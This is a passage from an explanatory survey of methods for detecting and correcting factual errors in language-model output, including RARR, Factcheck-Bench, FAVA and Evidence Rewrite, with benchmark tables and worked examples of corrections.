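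Some evidence suggests that readers prefer light editing. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) ran RARR and chain-of-verification on the same newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and let both search the web. In one summary, about the arrest of the founder of the media company Ozy, RARR replaced false words such as "thriving" and kept the sentence. Chain-of-verification wrote a longer text that reported the arrest, then added that there was no information about it. Twenty-five people rated ten summaries from each system, giving RARR an average of 0.68 out of 1 and chain-of-verification 0.54. Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference in length to the prompts, since RARR's contained six worked examples and chain-of-verification's had none. Ten summaries are a small sample, and the difference in ratings may be due more to the prompts than to the methods.

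### Does the edited passage still answer the question?

Preservation can also mean that a revised passage remains useful for answering its question. Gao and colleagues gave each revised passage and its question back to PaLM and asked for a short answer. On Natural Questions, RARR's edits improved the accuracy of these answers by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell for all three editors, by up to 2.6%.

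A passage about Homer Simpson suggests why reasoning suffers. The question was whether he needs the fingers of two hands to count to five. The draft claimed that he has five fingers and concluded that one hand is enough. RARR found an article about four-fingered cartoon characters and changed the five to a four, but left the conclusion alone. It has no step for checking what else must change when a fact changes. The revised premise is true, but it contradicts the conclusion, which is still wrong. The passage's attribution score still rose because the score treats each sentence separately.

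### What the agreement check and the questions contribute

Gao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of RARR one at a time to see which ones matter. They scored these experiments automatically, with a model judging whether an excerpt implied a sentence. The preservation score counted only character changes. Because of this scoring, the full system got 68.1 on Natural Questions instead of 57.0.

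| Version | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 68.1 | 60.0 | 43.1 |
| No agreement check | 62.8 | 60.0 | 41.2 |
| Whole passage as one search query | 63.8 | 46.4 | 34.0 |
| Each sentence as a search query | 67.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 |

Without the agreement check, PaLM edits the passage after every search, whether or not the evidence conflicts with it. On Natural Questions, this removes almost all the benefit of editing as measured by the automatic scores, where the unedited drafts get 62.6. In one case, the draft claimed that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned a general statement that ballast water from ships is a major route for invasive marine species. The excerpt didn't mention the starfish, but PaLM still replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water".

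Many of PaLM's answers resembled Wikipedia, so searching with the draft's own sentences worked well for finding the matching Wikipedia page. This made sentence queries look nearly as good as written questions, at least for the first two kinds of passage. When Gao and colleagues excluded Wikipedia from the search, full RARR, which uses questions, fell to 64.3 on Natural Questions, and the version with sentence queries fell to 60.3.

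Searching with the draft sentence itself can also favour sources that repeat its error. One draft claimed that California produces more peaches than Georgia or any other state. A search for that sentence found an article making the same claim, so the draft passed. RARR's own question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. Gao and colleagues treat the first article as outdated. Yet the version of RARR that found it scored higher, because it had no reason to edit the draft and so lost no points for preservation. The metrics don't show which article is right. Yes/no questions cause a similar problem in chain-of-verification.

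Model size matters most for editing. Replacing PaLM with a version about a ninth as large lowered the score on Natural Questions to 64.4, but using the smaller version only to write the search questions lowered it by less than a point. Switching from Google to Bing made almost no difference.

### When the search finds the wrong thing

In another passage, the draft was correct that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. RARR treated this as a contradiction and changed NBC to MeTV but kept the dates. The page and the draft did not conflict, because the page was about reruns and the draft was about the original broadcast. The limit on large edits cannot prevent this correction harm, because the change is only a few characters long.

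News was even harder because a summary might mention an ordinary person left homeless by a storm, and a search for the name would return pages about somebody else. On a set of news summaries, RARR's edits lowered the automatic attribution score from 18.3 to 16.9, with preservation at 92.9. EFEC and LaMDA raised their scores on the same set, but often by changing the summary's topic.

Search failures seem to outnumber editing failures. *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) examined 20 passages that still had low attribution after being processed by a system closely related to RARR. The search had missed the best evidence in 45% of cases, the questions had not covered the claim in another 35%, and editing had failed in 5%. The gap is wide, although the sample is tiny. Vladika's results point the same way. An AI judge rated the factuality of RARR's news summaries at 62 out of 100 when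 the model answered from memory, 60 when it used excerpts from Bing, and 67 when it used the original article, so search was of little use on this measure unless it led to the right document.

### Why RARR keeps claims it cannot attribute

RARR edits a claim only when it detects a disagreement with the evidence. If the evidence doesn't address a claim, RARR keeps it, even if the model invented it. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they also give reasons to be cautious about removing unsupported claims. Some sentences, such as "I agree", need no source, and which ones do is often a matter of judgement. Others are true but hard to source, such as the claim that video games require electricity, which few web pages mention.

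Keeping such claims also avoids a failure that Thorne and Vlachos found in their own system. Given the claim that the drama *Poldark* aired on HBO, and evidence that did not name the right channel, the system produced a safe but nearly uninformative correction, "Poldark premiered on TV".

A reader may assume the whole edited passage has been checked when the evidence covers only part of it. Gao and colleagues recommend marking the sentences that lack support. This matters more for RARR than for a system that only cites sources, because an edited text with a report attached looks finished.

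The RARR paper also avoids calling the method fact-checking, because a source that supports a claim may itself be wrong. Its scoring rule would hardly suit fact-checking, since annotators had to accept a sentence if any excerpt supported it, even if another contradicted it. RARR does not judge whether a source is trustworthy, but its operator can limit the search to a collection they trust.

### What later systems kept and changed

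PURR, by Chen and colleagues, kept RARR's task, metrics and report of five excerpts, but replaced the prompted editor with a much smaller model trained for editing. This model reads all the evidence at once, so its edits don't depend on the order of the searches. PURR edited a statement in about 2 seconds on one graphics card, while RARR took about 40 seconds on dozens of Google's specialised chips. PURR also scored better, with an automatic F1AP of 72.2 on Natural Questions compared with 67.2 for RARR. Despite the earlier result with the smaller PaLM, editing evidently didn't require a large model if the small one was suitably trained.

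Li and Flanigan (2024) criticize RARR for searching once for every question, which can mean dozens of searches for a long answer. Their method, *RAC*, searches once per answer, using the original request, and then checks the individual claims against the results. They also object that successive edits can introduce errors, and their test of RARR on biographies supports this. RARR raised the FActScore slightly, from 78.9 to 79.6, when GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from memory, but lowered it from 93.4 to 85.5 when the model had read retrieved documents before writing. As with self-correction, editing can do more harm when the draft is already good. When a draft already draws on retrieved documents, RAC therefore corrects only the claims that the documents contradict.

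Later designs differ most over claims that the evidence does not settle. Li and Flanigan keep them, as RARR does, after finding in early tests that deleting them made the results worse. In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) instruct their editor to remove such claims, and they weigh conflicting sources before deciding what is false. Their main score, factual precision, rewards these deletions, whereas F1AP penalises them.

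*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measured this trade-off on 916 answers that a detector had flagged, comparing deletion of unsupported claims with rewriting. One AI judge found unsupported content in 91.4% of the original answers, 65.3% after deletion and 70.5% after rewriting. Deletion kept 64.3% of the text, and rewriting kept 80.1%. Two other judges ranked the methods in the same order, though they disagreed widely about the percentages.

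Human annotators had found no fault with 176 of the 916 answers, but the system that Mulakkayala and colleagues built edited 83.5% of those. On Natural Questions, RARR left 90% of the passages with near-perfect attribution unchanged. The two tests used different texts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the systems' designs probably explain much of the gap. RARR edits only when it finds a disagreement between the passage and a source. The other system edits whenever its checker finds too little support, and where the checker could be compared with human annotations, only 40% of the claims it flagged were really unsupported.

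RARR checks only the size of an edit, while Mulakkayala and colleagues check each rewritten claim against the source again and reject it if it contains a name, date or number that the source does not. Of 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed. Looking for new names would not have caught the MeTV error, because MeTV appears in the source. A second check of the whole sentence might have shown that the page doesn't support the dates.

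## Factcheck-Bench tests each step from claim to correction

If a corrected answer still contains an error, a score for the whole answer doesn't show which step failed. The system may have skipped the claim, found no useful evidence, misread good evidence, or lost the correction while rewriting. PURR's developers had to inspect passages by hand to find the cause. Wang and colleagues built Factcheck-Bench so that researchers could test each step separately. It contains ChatGPT answers for which human annotators recorded the right result at every step, from splitting the answer into claims to correcting the text.

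### The king of Canada in eight steps

In the worked example, a user asks who the king of Canada is. ChatGPT replies that Canada is a constitutional monarchy "and as such, it does not have a king". It says Queen Elizabeth II was head of the "Republic of Canada" in 2021 and queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. It adds that she has been head of state for 20 years, is arguably the most popular monarch in Canadian history, and is in Canada's Walk of Fame.

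1. **Decomposition.** The answer yields nine claims. The sentence about 2021 alone contains three: Canada is a republic, the Queen was its head in 2021, and she was queen of 15 other realms.
2. **Making claims stand alone.** "It does not have a king" needs a subject, and "15 other realms" makes sense only as "15 realms other than Canada".
3. **Choosing what to check.** The Queen's popularity is an opinion. That many prominent people are in the Walk of Fame is a fact, but not one worth checking. Seven claims remain.
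4. **Evidence.** A model writes search questions for each claim, and the system keeps the five most relevant passages that Google returns.
5. **Stance.** Each passage completely supports the claim, partially supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant. For the 20 years as head of state, one passage gives partial support, two refute the claim and two are irrelevant. All five passages for the Queen's place in the Walk of Fame are irrelevant.
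6. **Decision to correct.** Three claims are true. The claims that Canada has no king and is a republic are false. The other two need a further search, after which the example treats both as false.
7. **Claim editing.** "No king" becomes King Charles III, and 20 years becomes 70. The editor deletes the claims about the republic and the Walk of Fame.
8. **Final revision.** The editor puts the claims back in their original order, removes repetition and changes as little else as possible.

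Two of these decisions are less clear than they look. In 2021 Canada had a queen and no king, so the verdict on that claim depends on the date. Five irrelevant passages don't show that the Queen is missing from the Walk of Fame, so if the further search also found nothing, that claim is undetermined.

Partial support covers claims that a system has not fully split. For example, a passage that mentions only Elon Musk's role as CEO supports a third of the claim that he is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. When passages conflict, the annotators weigh the number of passages on each side and the reliability of the sources. If the evidence supports one part of a claim and refutes another, they edit only the refuted part.

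### Answers chosen for their errors

Wang and colleagues wanted answers with many factual errors, so the benchmark doesn't show how often ChatGPT was wrong in general. They began with 45 questions, some from failures users had posted online and others they wrote themselves. They also took about 1,100 questions from Dolly, a public collection written by employees of the software company Databricks, and kept only those whose answers had an automatic FActScore below 20%. After they discarded unsuitable cases, 94 answers remained.

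Seven of the discarded answers described a procedure. Checking facts one at a time can't show whether the steps of a recipe are in the right order.

Ten annotators who knew fact-checking worked in pairs and settled disagreements by discussion. Checking a 400-word answer without software took more than four hours. With a tool that proposed claims and evidence, checking an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes.

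The 94 answers contained 678 claims, of which 661 were worth checking. Each of those had five passages of evidence, for a total of 3,305. The annotators found 472 claims true and 159 false, and could not settle 30 even after searching by hand. Errors appeared in 61 of the answers.

The automatic search was a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues report that 2,057 of the 3,305 passages were irrelevant. For 222 claims, the annotators couldn't reach a verdict from the passages and had to search for themselves. Those claims included 76 of the 159 false ones (48%) but only 125 of the 472 true ones (26%). A fully automatic checker relying on this search would have lacked good evidence for nearly half of the false claims. False claims are probably harder to search for because few pages deny something that only the model has said.

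### Where the models of 2023 went wrong

ChatGPT split sentences into claims well. It produced the same number of claims as the annotators for 211 of the 277 sentences that contained facts, and the wording was similar. The agreement is somewhat inflated because the annotators started from ChatGPT's list, but newer evidence also suggests that splitting goes wrong fairly rarely. A manual review of 120 split passages for *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, found problems in eleven. The problems were mostly minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

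Choosing what to check was harder. ChatGPT skipped 46 of the 277 factual sentences, and any error in a skipped sentence reaches the reader. Marking every sentence for checking would have been correct for 89% of sentences, compared with 81% for ChatGPT's choices. Checking everything takes more work, but it seems the safer choice for short answers. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gave the model background from Wikipedia before it decided whether a claim was checkable. This helped in several settings, though the size of the improvement varied with the data and the model.

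ChatGPT was also poor at recognising evidence against a claim. When it labelled a passage as refuting a claim, it was right only 14% of the time. A smaller model trained to compare pairs of texts was right 15% of the time. Only 161 of the 3,305 passages were refuting, so even a modest rate of false alarms was enough to outnumber the correct labels.

The next test covered the verdict on the whole claim. It included the search service Perplexity, the checkers from FActScore, and Factcheck-GPT, which Wang and colleagues built from GPT-4 and Google search. The last column shows the share of true claims that each checker failed to recognise as true.

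| Checker | Evidence | Precision on false claims | Recall on false claims | F1 | True claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every claim false | None | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 100% |
| FActScore with Llama | Wikipedia | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 26% |
| FActScore with Llama | Web | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Web | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 26% |
| Perplexity | Web | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 27% |
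| Factcheck-GPT | Web | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 29% |

Factcheck-GPT had the best F1, but about 48% of the claims it flagged as false were not false. An editor that rewrote every flagged claim would rewrite nearly as many sound claims as false ones, and each needless rewrite could introduce a correction harm. The editor would also miss a fifth of the false claims.

Factcheck-GPT's lead over Perplexity may not be real. It caught slightly more false claims and missed slightly more true ones. Two checkers this similar could hardly have precisions as different as 0.52 and 0.40 on the same set of claims. The other rows fit a test in which 19% of the claims were false, although 159 of the 661 claims (24%) were labelled false. Factcheck-GPT's figures fit only if about 28% were false, which is roughly the share when the 30 undetermined claims are also counted as false.

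Suppose instead that Factcheck-GPT had checked 1,000 claims of which 190 were false, and had flagged the 29% of true claims that it missed:

- false claims flagged: 190 × 0.80 = 152
- true claims flagged: 810 × 0.29 ≈ 235
- precision: 152 ÷ (152 + 235) ≈ 0.39

Its F1 would then be about 0.53, the same as Perplexity's, and about 61 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

### Why similarity is a poor score for revisions

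For the last step, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the 61 faulty answers with lists of correct claims, and asked each model to correct the errors while keeping the style. Each model did this twice, once with the original question and once without. Six raters then chose the best of the four versions without knowing which model had written each one. They looked first for remaining errors, then for preserved style, then for fluency.

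Two of the automatic measures were edit distance and BERTScore. Edit distance measures how much each revision changed the original, with 0 meaning no change. BERTScore uses a language model to compare each revision's meaning with that of the human correction.

| Version | Edit distance from original | BERTScore against human correction | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer, errors included | 0 | 0.955 | Not rated |
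| ChatGPT, without question | 0.207 | 0.953 | 10 |
| ChatGPT, with question | 0.222 | 0.956 | 13 |
| GPT-4, without question | 0.275 | 0.954 | 28 |
| GPT-4, with question | 0.286 | 0.953 | 15 |

The raters preferred GPT-4's versions 43 times and ChatGPT's 23 times. ChatGPT's versions scored better on edit distance because they changed less. BERTScores were nearly the same for all the revisions and for the uncorrected answers, which scored 0.955. A false date or name is a tiny part of a paragraph's meaning, so a text can be very similar to the right answer and still be wrong.

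An answer about the US Supreme Court shows how light editing can introduce a new error. ChatGPT had named William O. Douglas as the oldest justice in 1980, and added that he was born in 1898 and served from 1939 until he retired in 1975. The right answer was William J. Brennan Jr. When ChatGPT revised the answer without being given the question, it put Brennan's name in the first sentence but left the next one unchanged, so "He was born on October 16, 1898" now wrongly referred to Brennan. GPT-4 rewrote more of the passage and did not mix up the two men, and the raters preferred its version. The human annotators kept just one sentence, naming Brennan.

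On average, the human corrections had an edit distance of 0.354 from the originals, more than any of the models' versions. These larger edits would lower preservation scores based on wording, such as RARR's, but such scores don't measure whether an edit was right. To determine that, someone has to check the claims again after the revision, including those the editor meant to leave alone.

### Newer checkers and what their scores hide

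Many newer tests cover only the verdict on a claim, with the document already supplied. One widely used collection is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced along with a small checker of the same name. It combined ten sets of claims that people had labelled, including those from Factcheck-Bench. The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims flagged) ÷ 2

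GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, and the small checker averaged 74.7% at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The leaderboard has since grown to eleven datasets. *GauntletScore* (2026) matches the best published checkers on it, but warns that two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors, and that this score can obscure how many unsupported claims a checker catches.

Factcheck-GPT correctly labelled 71% of true claims and 80% of false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, but nearly half of the claims it flagged as false were true. Precision falls further when errors are rarer. If only one claim in ten were false and these rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the flagged claims would be true. Newer models that make fewer errors therefore need checkers that raise far fewer false alarms.

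The human labels are imperfect too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language models and one specialised checker on examples from 14 benchmarks. About 16% of the examples were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the models' ranking substantially. The strongest general models did very well when the prompt included a few worked examples, which earlier comparisons had often left out. Small specialised checkers were cheaper but struggled more with claims that required complex reasoning. A one- or two-point difference on a leaderboard may therefore reflect the labels or the prompt more than the checker.

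Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, returned to testing separate steps. They asked 16 models, most released in 2025, to split complex claims, summarise evidence, and give a verdict with reasons. Four of the models also judged the others' work, comparing two outputs at a time.

| Model | Overall rank | Rating | Correct verdicts |
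|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1,320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1,128 | 55.1% |
| o4-mini | 3 | 1,108 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1,084 | 66.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct verdicts but came fourth overall. The ratings work like chess ratings, and the gap between o3 and Gemini implies that the judges would prefer o3's work about 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone gives an incomplete view. That is fair, but DeepSeek-R1's second place suggests that the judges also rewarded well-written explanations of wrong verdicts. The judges' joint vote matched human choices in 75 of 100 sampled comparisons.

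The ranking also gives little evidence about searching, the step that often failed in Factcheck-Bench, because each model received only the title and snippet of Google's top result for the whole claim.

Lin and colleagues also reversed the meaning of 85 claims that all 16 models had judged correctly. Average accuracy fell to 68% on the reversed claims. Some drop was likely, since they had picked claims on which no model had failed, but a checker that knew the facts should have judged most of them correctly even when reversed.

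### Does splitting claims help?

Researchers disagree about whether splitting an answer into small claims improves the verdicts. An example from *MiniCheck* shows why it might. A summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the point about weather and disagrees only about labour. Most of the sentence is right, so a checker that judges it as a whole could easily miss the error about weather.

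*CREDENCE* (2026) describes the same danger, in which strong support for two parts of a claim masks evidence against the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error of this kind in its own system, where the checker accepted compound claims on partial evidence when the system treated them as single units.

Yet splitting made little difference on LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the best small checker's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Splitting also nearly doubled the cost of running GPT-4 on the test, from $107 to $212. *MiniCheck* therefore advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. Its own checker perhaps had less to gain because it was trained to consider every fact in a sentence.

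Splitting also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. In these tests, a sentence counted as supported only if all its parts did. If a checker accepts a true part 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept a true sentence with four parts only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time. A majority vote would avoid this, but it would also accept a sentence with three supported parts and one contradicted part, which is the error that splitting was meant to prevent.

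*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) may explain much of the disagreement. On one collection of claims, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when each part had its own matching evidence, but the gain almost vanished when every part had the same evidence as the whole claim. On another collection, poorly matched parts lowered F1 by about 0.07. LLM-AggreFact mostly resembles the shared-evidence case, since each part of a sentence is compared with the same document.

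Splitting can also distract a model. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested claims about numbers and found that breaking them into yes/no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model away from the central fact. When the model reasoned through the whole claim several times, it already covered the claim's different aspects, so splitting added little.

The case for splitting is stronger for search. *MiniCheck* notes that a system may still need separate claims to find the right documents. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, give the example of a claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on April 6. A search for the rally confirms that it took place. But Howrah voted on April 10, and campaigning had to stop only 48 hours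 beforehand, so the claim is false. A checker needs separate queries to find facts like these, which the claim doesn't mention.

V and colleagues generated such queries for about 15,000 claims and trained a model on the evidence they found. Its average F1 across three verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.51 without evidence and 0.63 with professional fact-checkers' articles. The queries had an advantage, because the model that wrote them had access to those articles.

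How finely to split text into claims is also an open question. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed rule works badly for some claims because sentences differ in how many facts they contain. Wang and colleagues would keep "eggs and sugar" together in a recipe, though a strict rule would separate them.

How claims are prepared can greatly change a factuality score. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored the same model-written biographies in several ways. Splitting them into claims gave an average of 33.0%, and splitting them and then adding missing context to each claim gave 46.0%. Adding the context first, splitting afterwards and showing the checker both versions gave 61.5%. Factual precision scores are therefore comparable only if the systems prepared the claims in the same way.

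Adding context can also change what the checker is judging. Wanner and colleagues give the example of the claim "He was a director", from a false sentence about Quentin Tarantino. With context, it becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Tarantino is a director, but he wasn't one in the 1930s, so a true claim becomes false. They solve this by showing the checker both versions and asking only about the short one.

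*The Warrant Gap* (2026) suggests a different compromise. Its system uses the parts of a claim to organise the evidence but judges each piece of evidence against the whole claim. This looks well suited to rewriting, because an editor needs to know which words are wrong, which a single verdict on a long sentence doesn't show.

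## FAVA and Evidence Rewrite train models on corrected text

FAVA, a system from 2024, uses pairs of faulty and corrected passages to train an editor that repairs other models' answers. Evidence Rewrite, from August 2026, corrects a set of answers and trains the answering model on the corrected versions, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who has the draft can compare it with an editor's version, but a model trained on corrected answers produces only a new answer, so its users never see what the correction changed.

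### Six types of error

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduces FAVA, which is designed to mark the exact words that contain each error and name its type, because the type determines the repair. The paper illustrates the types with false or doubtful statements about the footballer Lionel Messi.

| Type | Example | Repair |
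|---|---|---|
| Entity | Messi was born on June 12, 1987 | Replace 12 with 24 |
| Relation | Messi acquired the club PSG | Replace "acquired" with "was acquired by" |
| Contradictory sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | Remove |
| Invented | Messi is known for his airplane kick | Remove |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | Remove |
| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing for his family | Remove |

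Because unverifiable statements are undetermined claims, this scheme removes text that may be true and that RARR would keep. It also counts opinions as errors, whereas Factcheck-Bench leaves them unchecked. The boundaries between error types are loose. For example, changing "was never" to "was" would repair the sentence about the captaincy, although its error type is defined as one that a small edit can't fix. Annotators reached only 60.3% agreement on the exact error type.

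Entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors that annotators found in answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, so an editor that only replaced wrong names and dates would miss about half of all the errors.

### How FAVA learns from inserted errors

To train an editor, Mishra and colleagues needed thousands of faulty passages with known corrections. They worked backwards from good text.

1. ChatGPT rephrases a Wikipedia passage as a blog post, speech or news report, without adding facts.
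2. ChatGPT or GPT-4 inserts errors, one type at a time, and tags each one. One passage, about the arcade game *Solvalou*, mentions a console called the 3DO Interactive Multiplayer. The inserted errors change "Multiplayer" to "Singleplayer", add a made-up award and call the game a masterpiece.
3. A program reverses the tags. The faulty passage becomes the input. The output is the same passage with tags that restore "Multiplayer" and mark the award and the praise for removal.
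4. The original Wikipedia passage goes in as evidence, mixed with four related paragraphs.

The process produced 35,074 training pairs, including 5,000 based on questions and answers, and cost about $3,000. Inserting one type of error at a time made the errors more realistic. Human reviewers rated their quality 1.36 out of 2, compared with 0.9 for errors inserted all at once.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama 2 chat model on these pairs. For each new answer, FAVA's retriever finds five relevant Wikipedia documents. The trained model takes these documents and the answer as input and returns a marked-up version of the answer, with no separate steps for splitting claims or writing search questions.

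FAVA scored an F1 of 48.1% for finding and naming errors in ChatGPT's answers, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4 and 24.4% for ChatGPT with retrieved documents. GPT-4 had no documents because supplying them would have cost too much, so the test doesn't show how well it would have done with the same evidence.

The editing test scored biographies with FActScore. FAVA raised the score from 42.5 to 51.8 for Alpaca 13B, an early open model, and from 66.7 to 70.0 for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT edited its own biographies with retrieved documents, the score fell to 62.7. A separate comparison on Alpaca's biographies varied the retrieved documents FAVA used. One document raised the score by 1.7 points, five raised it by 4.5, and including the introduction to the subject's own page raised it by 7.6.

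A model can raise its FActScore by deleting claims, so a human check of the edits is more informative. Reviewers examined 50 of FAVA's outputs and judged 63.5% of the edits correct, compared with 17.2% for ChatGPT with documents. Even so, more than a third of FAVA's edits were wrong. It flagged an average of 2.4 errors per passage, so if every flag led to an edit, the average passage received nearly one wrong edit.

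The error types are also useful without special training. In *PFME*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an ordinary Llama 3 model work through each answer sentence by sentence, using prompts based on the same six types. FActScore rose by 16.2 points for Alpaca 13B and 4.6 for ChatGPT, more than with FAVA. The larger gain may not reflect better correction, because the system used a newer model and, for this test, deleted every sentence it labelled contradictory, invented, subjective or unverifiable.

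### Small tuned models against a larger general one

Other developers have adapted FAVA's method. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a small Llama model trained on data in several languages, with one type of error instead of six. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) applied the method to questions about financial reports and added error types for numbers and dates. In one training example, the due date of a utility's bonds changes from September 2018 to August 2008.

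Tan and colleagues at Pegasi AI trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on such examples and compared it with OpenAI's o3, which they only prompted. Three other models each scored the edited text by the percentage of its facts that agreed with the source.

| Test errors | Text or editor | Detection F1 | Editing, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Editing, o3-mini as judge | Editing, Llama Scout as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
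| FAVA's | Unedited | – | 34.4 | 34.5 | 41.2 |
| FAVA's | o3 | 69.8 | 92.6 | 95.3 | 89.9 |
| FAVA's | Tuned Phi-4 | 79.8 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Financial | Unedited | – | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Financial | o3 | 71.9 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| Financial | Tuned Phi-4 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |

The tuned model was better at finding and labelling errors, but o3 was better at correcting them in five of the six comparisons. Tan and colleagues suggest that o3 checks facts better but follows the required format less consistently, which would lower its detection score. The tuned model also had an advantage because the test errors came from the same collections of inserted errors as its training data, and these may differ from real mistakes.

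It is slightly unclear which larger model was used, because the paper describes o3 as another name for GPT-4o, though the two are separate models. Even so, the results suggest that a small tuned editor can be useful at low cost. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap general model, left the financial text about as inaccurate as before.

### Evidence Rewrite corrects the training answers

After a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, developers usually teach it to follow instructions with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, argue that this can encourage hallucination, because examples containing facts the model had not already learned teach it to produce confident details whether or not it knows them. The remedy they study, knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, limits the examples to what the model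 already knows.

Evidence Rewrite builds such examples from the model's own writing. Becker and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using 3,468 prompts from the public Open Assistant collection. GPT-4o-mini did all the sorting, checking and rewriting.

1. GPT-4o-mini decides whether a prompt needs factual knowledge. If it doesn't, the human-written answer stays.
2. For the other prompts, the base model writes an answer, then a version twice as long with more facts.
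3. GPT-4o-mini splits the longer answer into claims.
4. For each claim, the system finds relevant Wikipedia pages and selects the five best passages.
5. GPT-4o-mini labels the claim supported or not supported.
6. GPT-4o-mini writes a new answer from the supported claims alone. If too few remain, the new answer says that the model doesn't know.
7. The base model trains on the resulting answers.

Unlike RARR, this process never replaces a false claim with the right fact. That would defeat the purpose, since the base model may not know the fact. Because it uses only two labels, it discards undetermined claims along with contradicted ones.

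Becker and colleagues compared it with four other ways of preparing the same training set:

- Standard fine-tuning uses the human-written answers.
- FLAME uses the base model's own answers to factual prompts, unchecked.
- UNIT-cut removes claims from the human answers if the base model gives them a low probability.
- Recall Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues also introduced, asks the base model five questions about each claim in the human answers. It removes a claim if too few of the model's replies agree with it or too many contradict it.

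The trained models were tested on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, which asks about 500 varied subjects, half of them without Wikipedia pages. The percentages leave out refusals and claims that could not be settled from the evidence.

| Training method | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals |
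|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 |
| Evidence Rewrite without longer drafts | 37.8% | 2,453 | 14 | 79.2% | 6,344 | 4 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 |

Compared with standard fine-tuning, Evidence Rewrite cut the unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 5,000, but it also cut the supported claims by 28%. On WildHalu, supported claims fell by less than 3%. Asking for longer drafts recovered much of the detail that filtering had removed.

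FLAME is the most useful comparison for judging the Wikipedia check, because FLAME and Evidence Rewrite both start from the base model's own answers. FLAME did no better than standard fine-tuning, so a model's own answers are not safe training material just because the model wrote them. But UNIT-cut, which filters human answers by the model's confidence and consults no source, beat Evidence Rewrite on both accuracy and detail, at least in this experiment.

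Recall Rewrite had the highest accuracy, largely because it refused about half of the biographies. Its FActScore was 76.4 even though only 56.2% of its claims were supported, because the score counts a refusal as fully supported. The method also removes true statements. For example, it deleted the fact that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe because the base model kept answering 27%.

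A further experiment supports the idea behind all these methods. Becker and colleagues varied the share of factual claims in the training answers that the base model could already recall, as judged by Recall Rewrite. When it could recall all of them, 51.8% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were supported. The figure was about 39% when it could recall half or none. The experiment used one small model, and the number of claims per answer also varied somewhat.

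On three tests of recognising questions that have no answer, the model trained with Evidence Rewrite refused slightly fewer of these questions than the model with standard training. It averaged 68.2 on general tasks such as programming and arithmetic, compared with 69.8 for the standard model.

### Models can memorize false statements they have retracted

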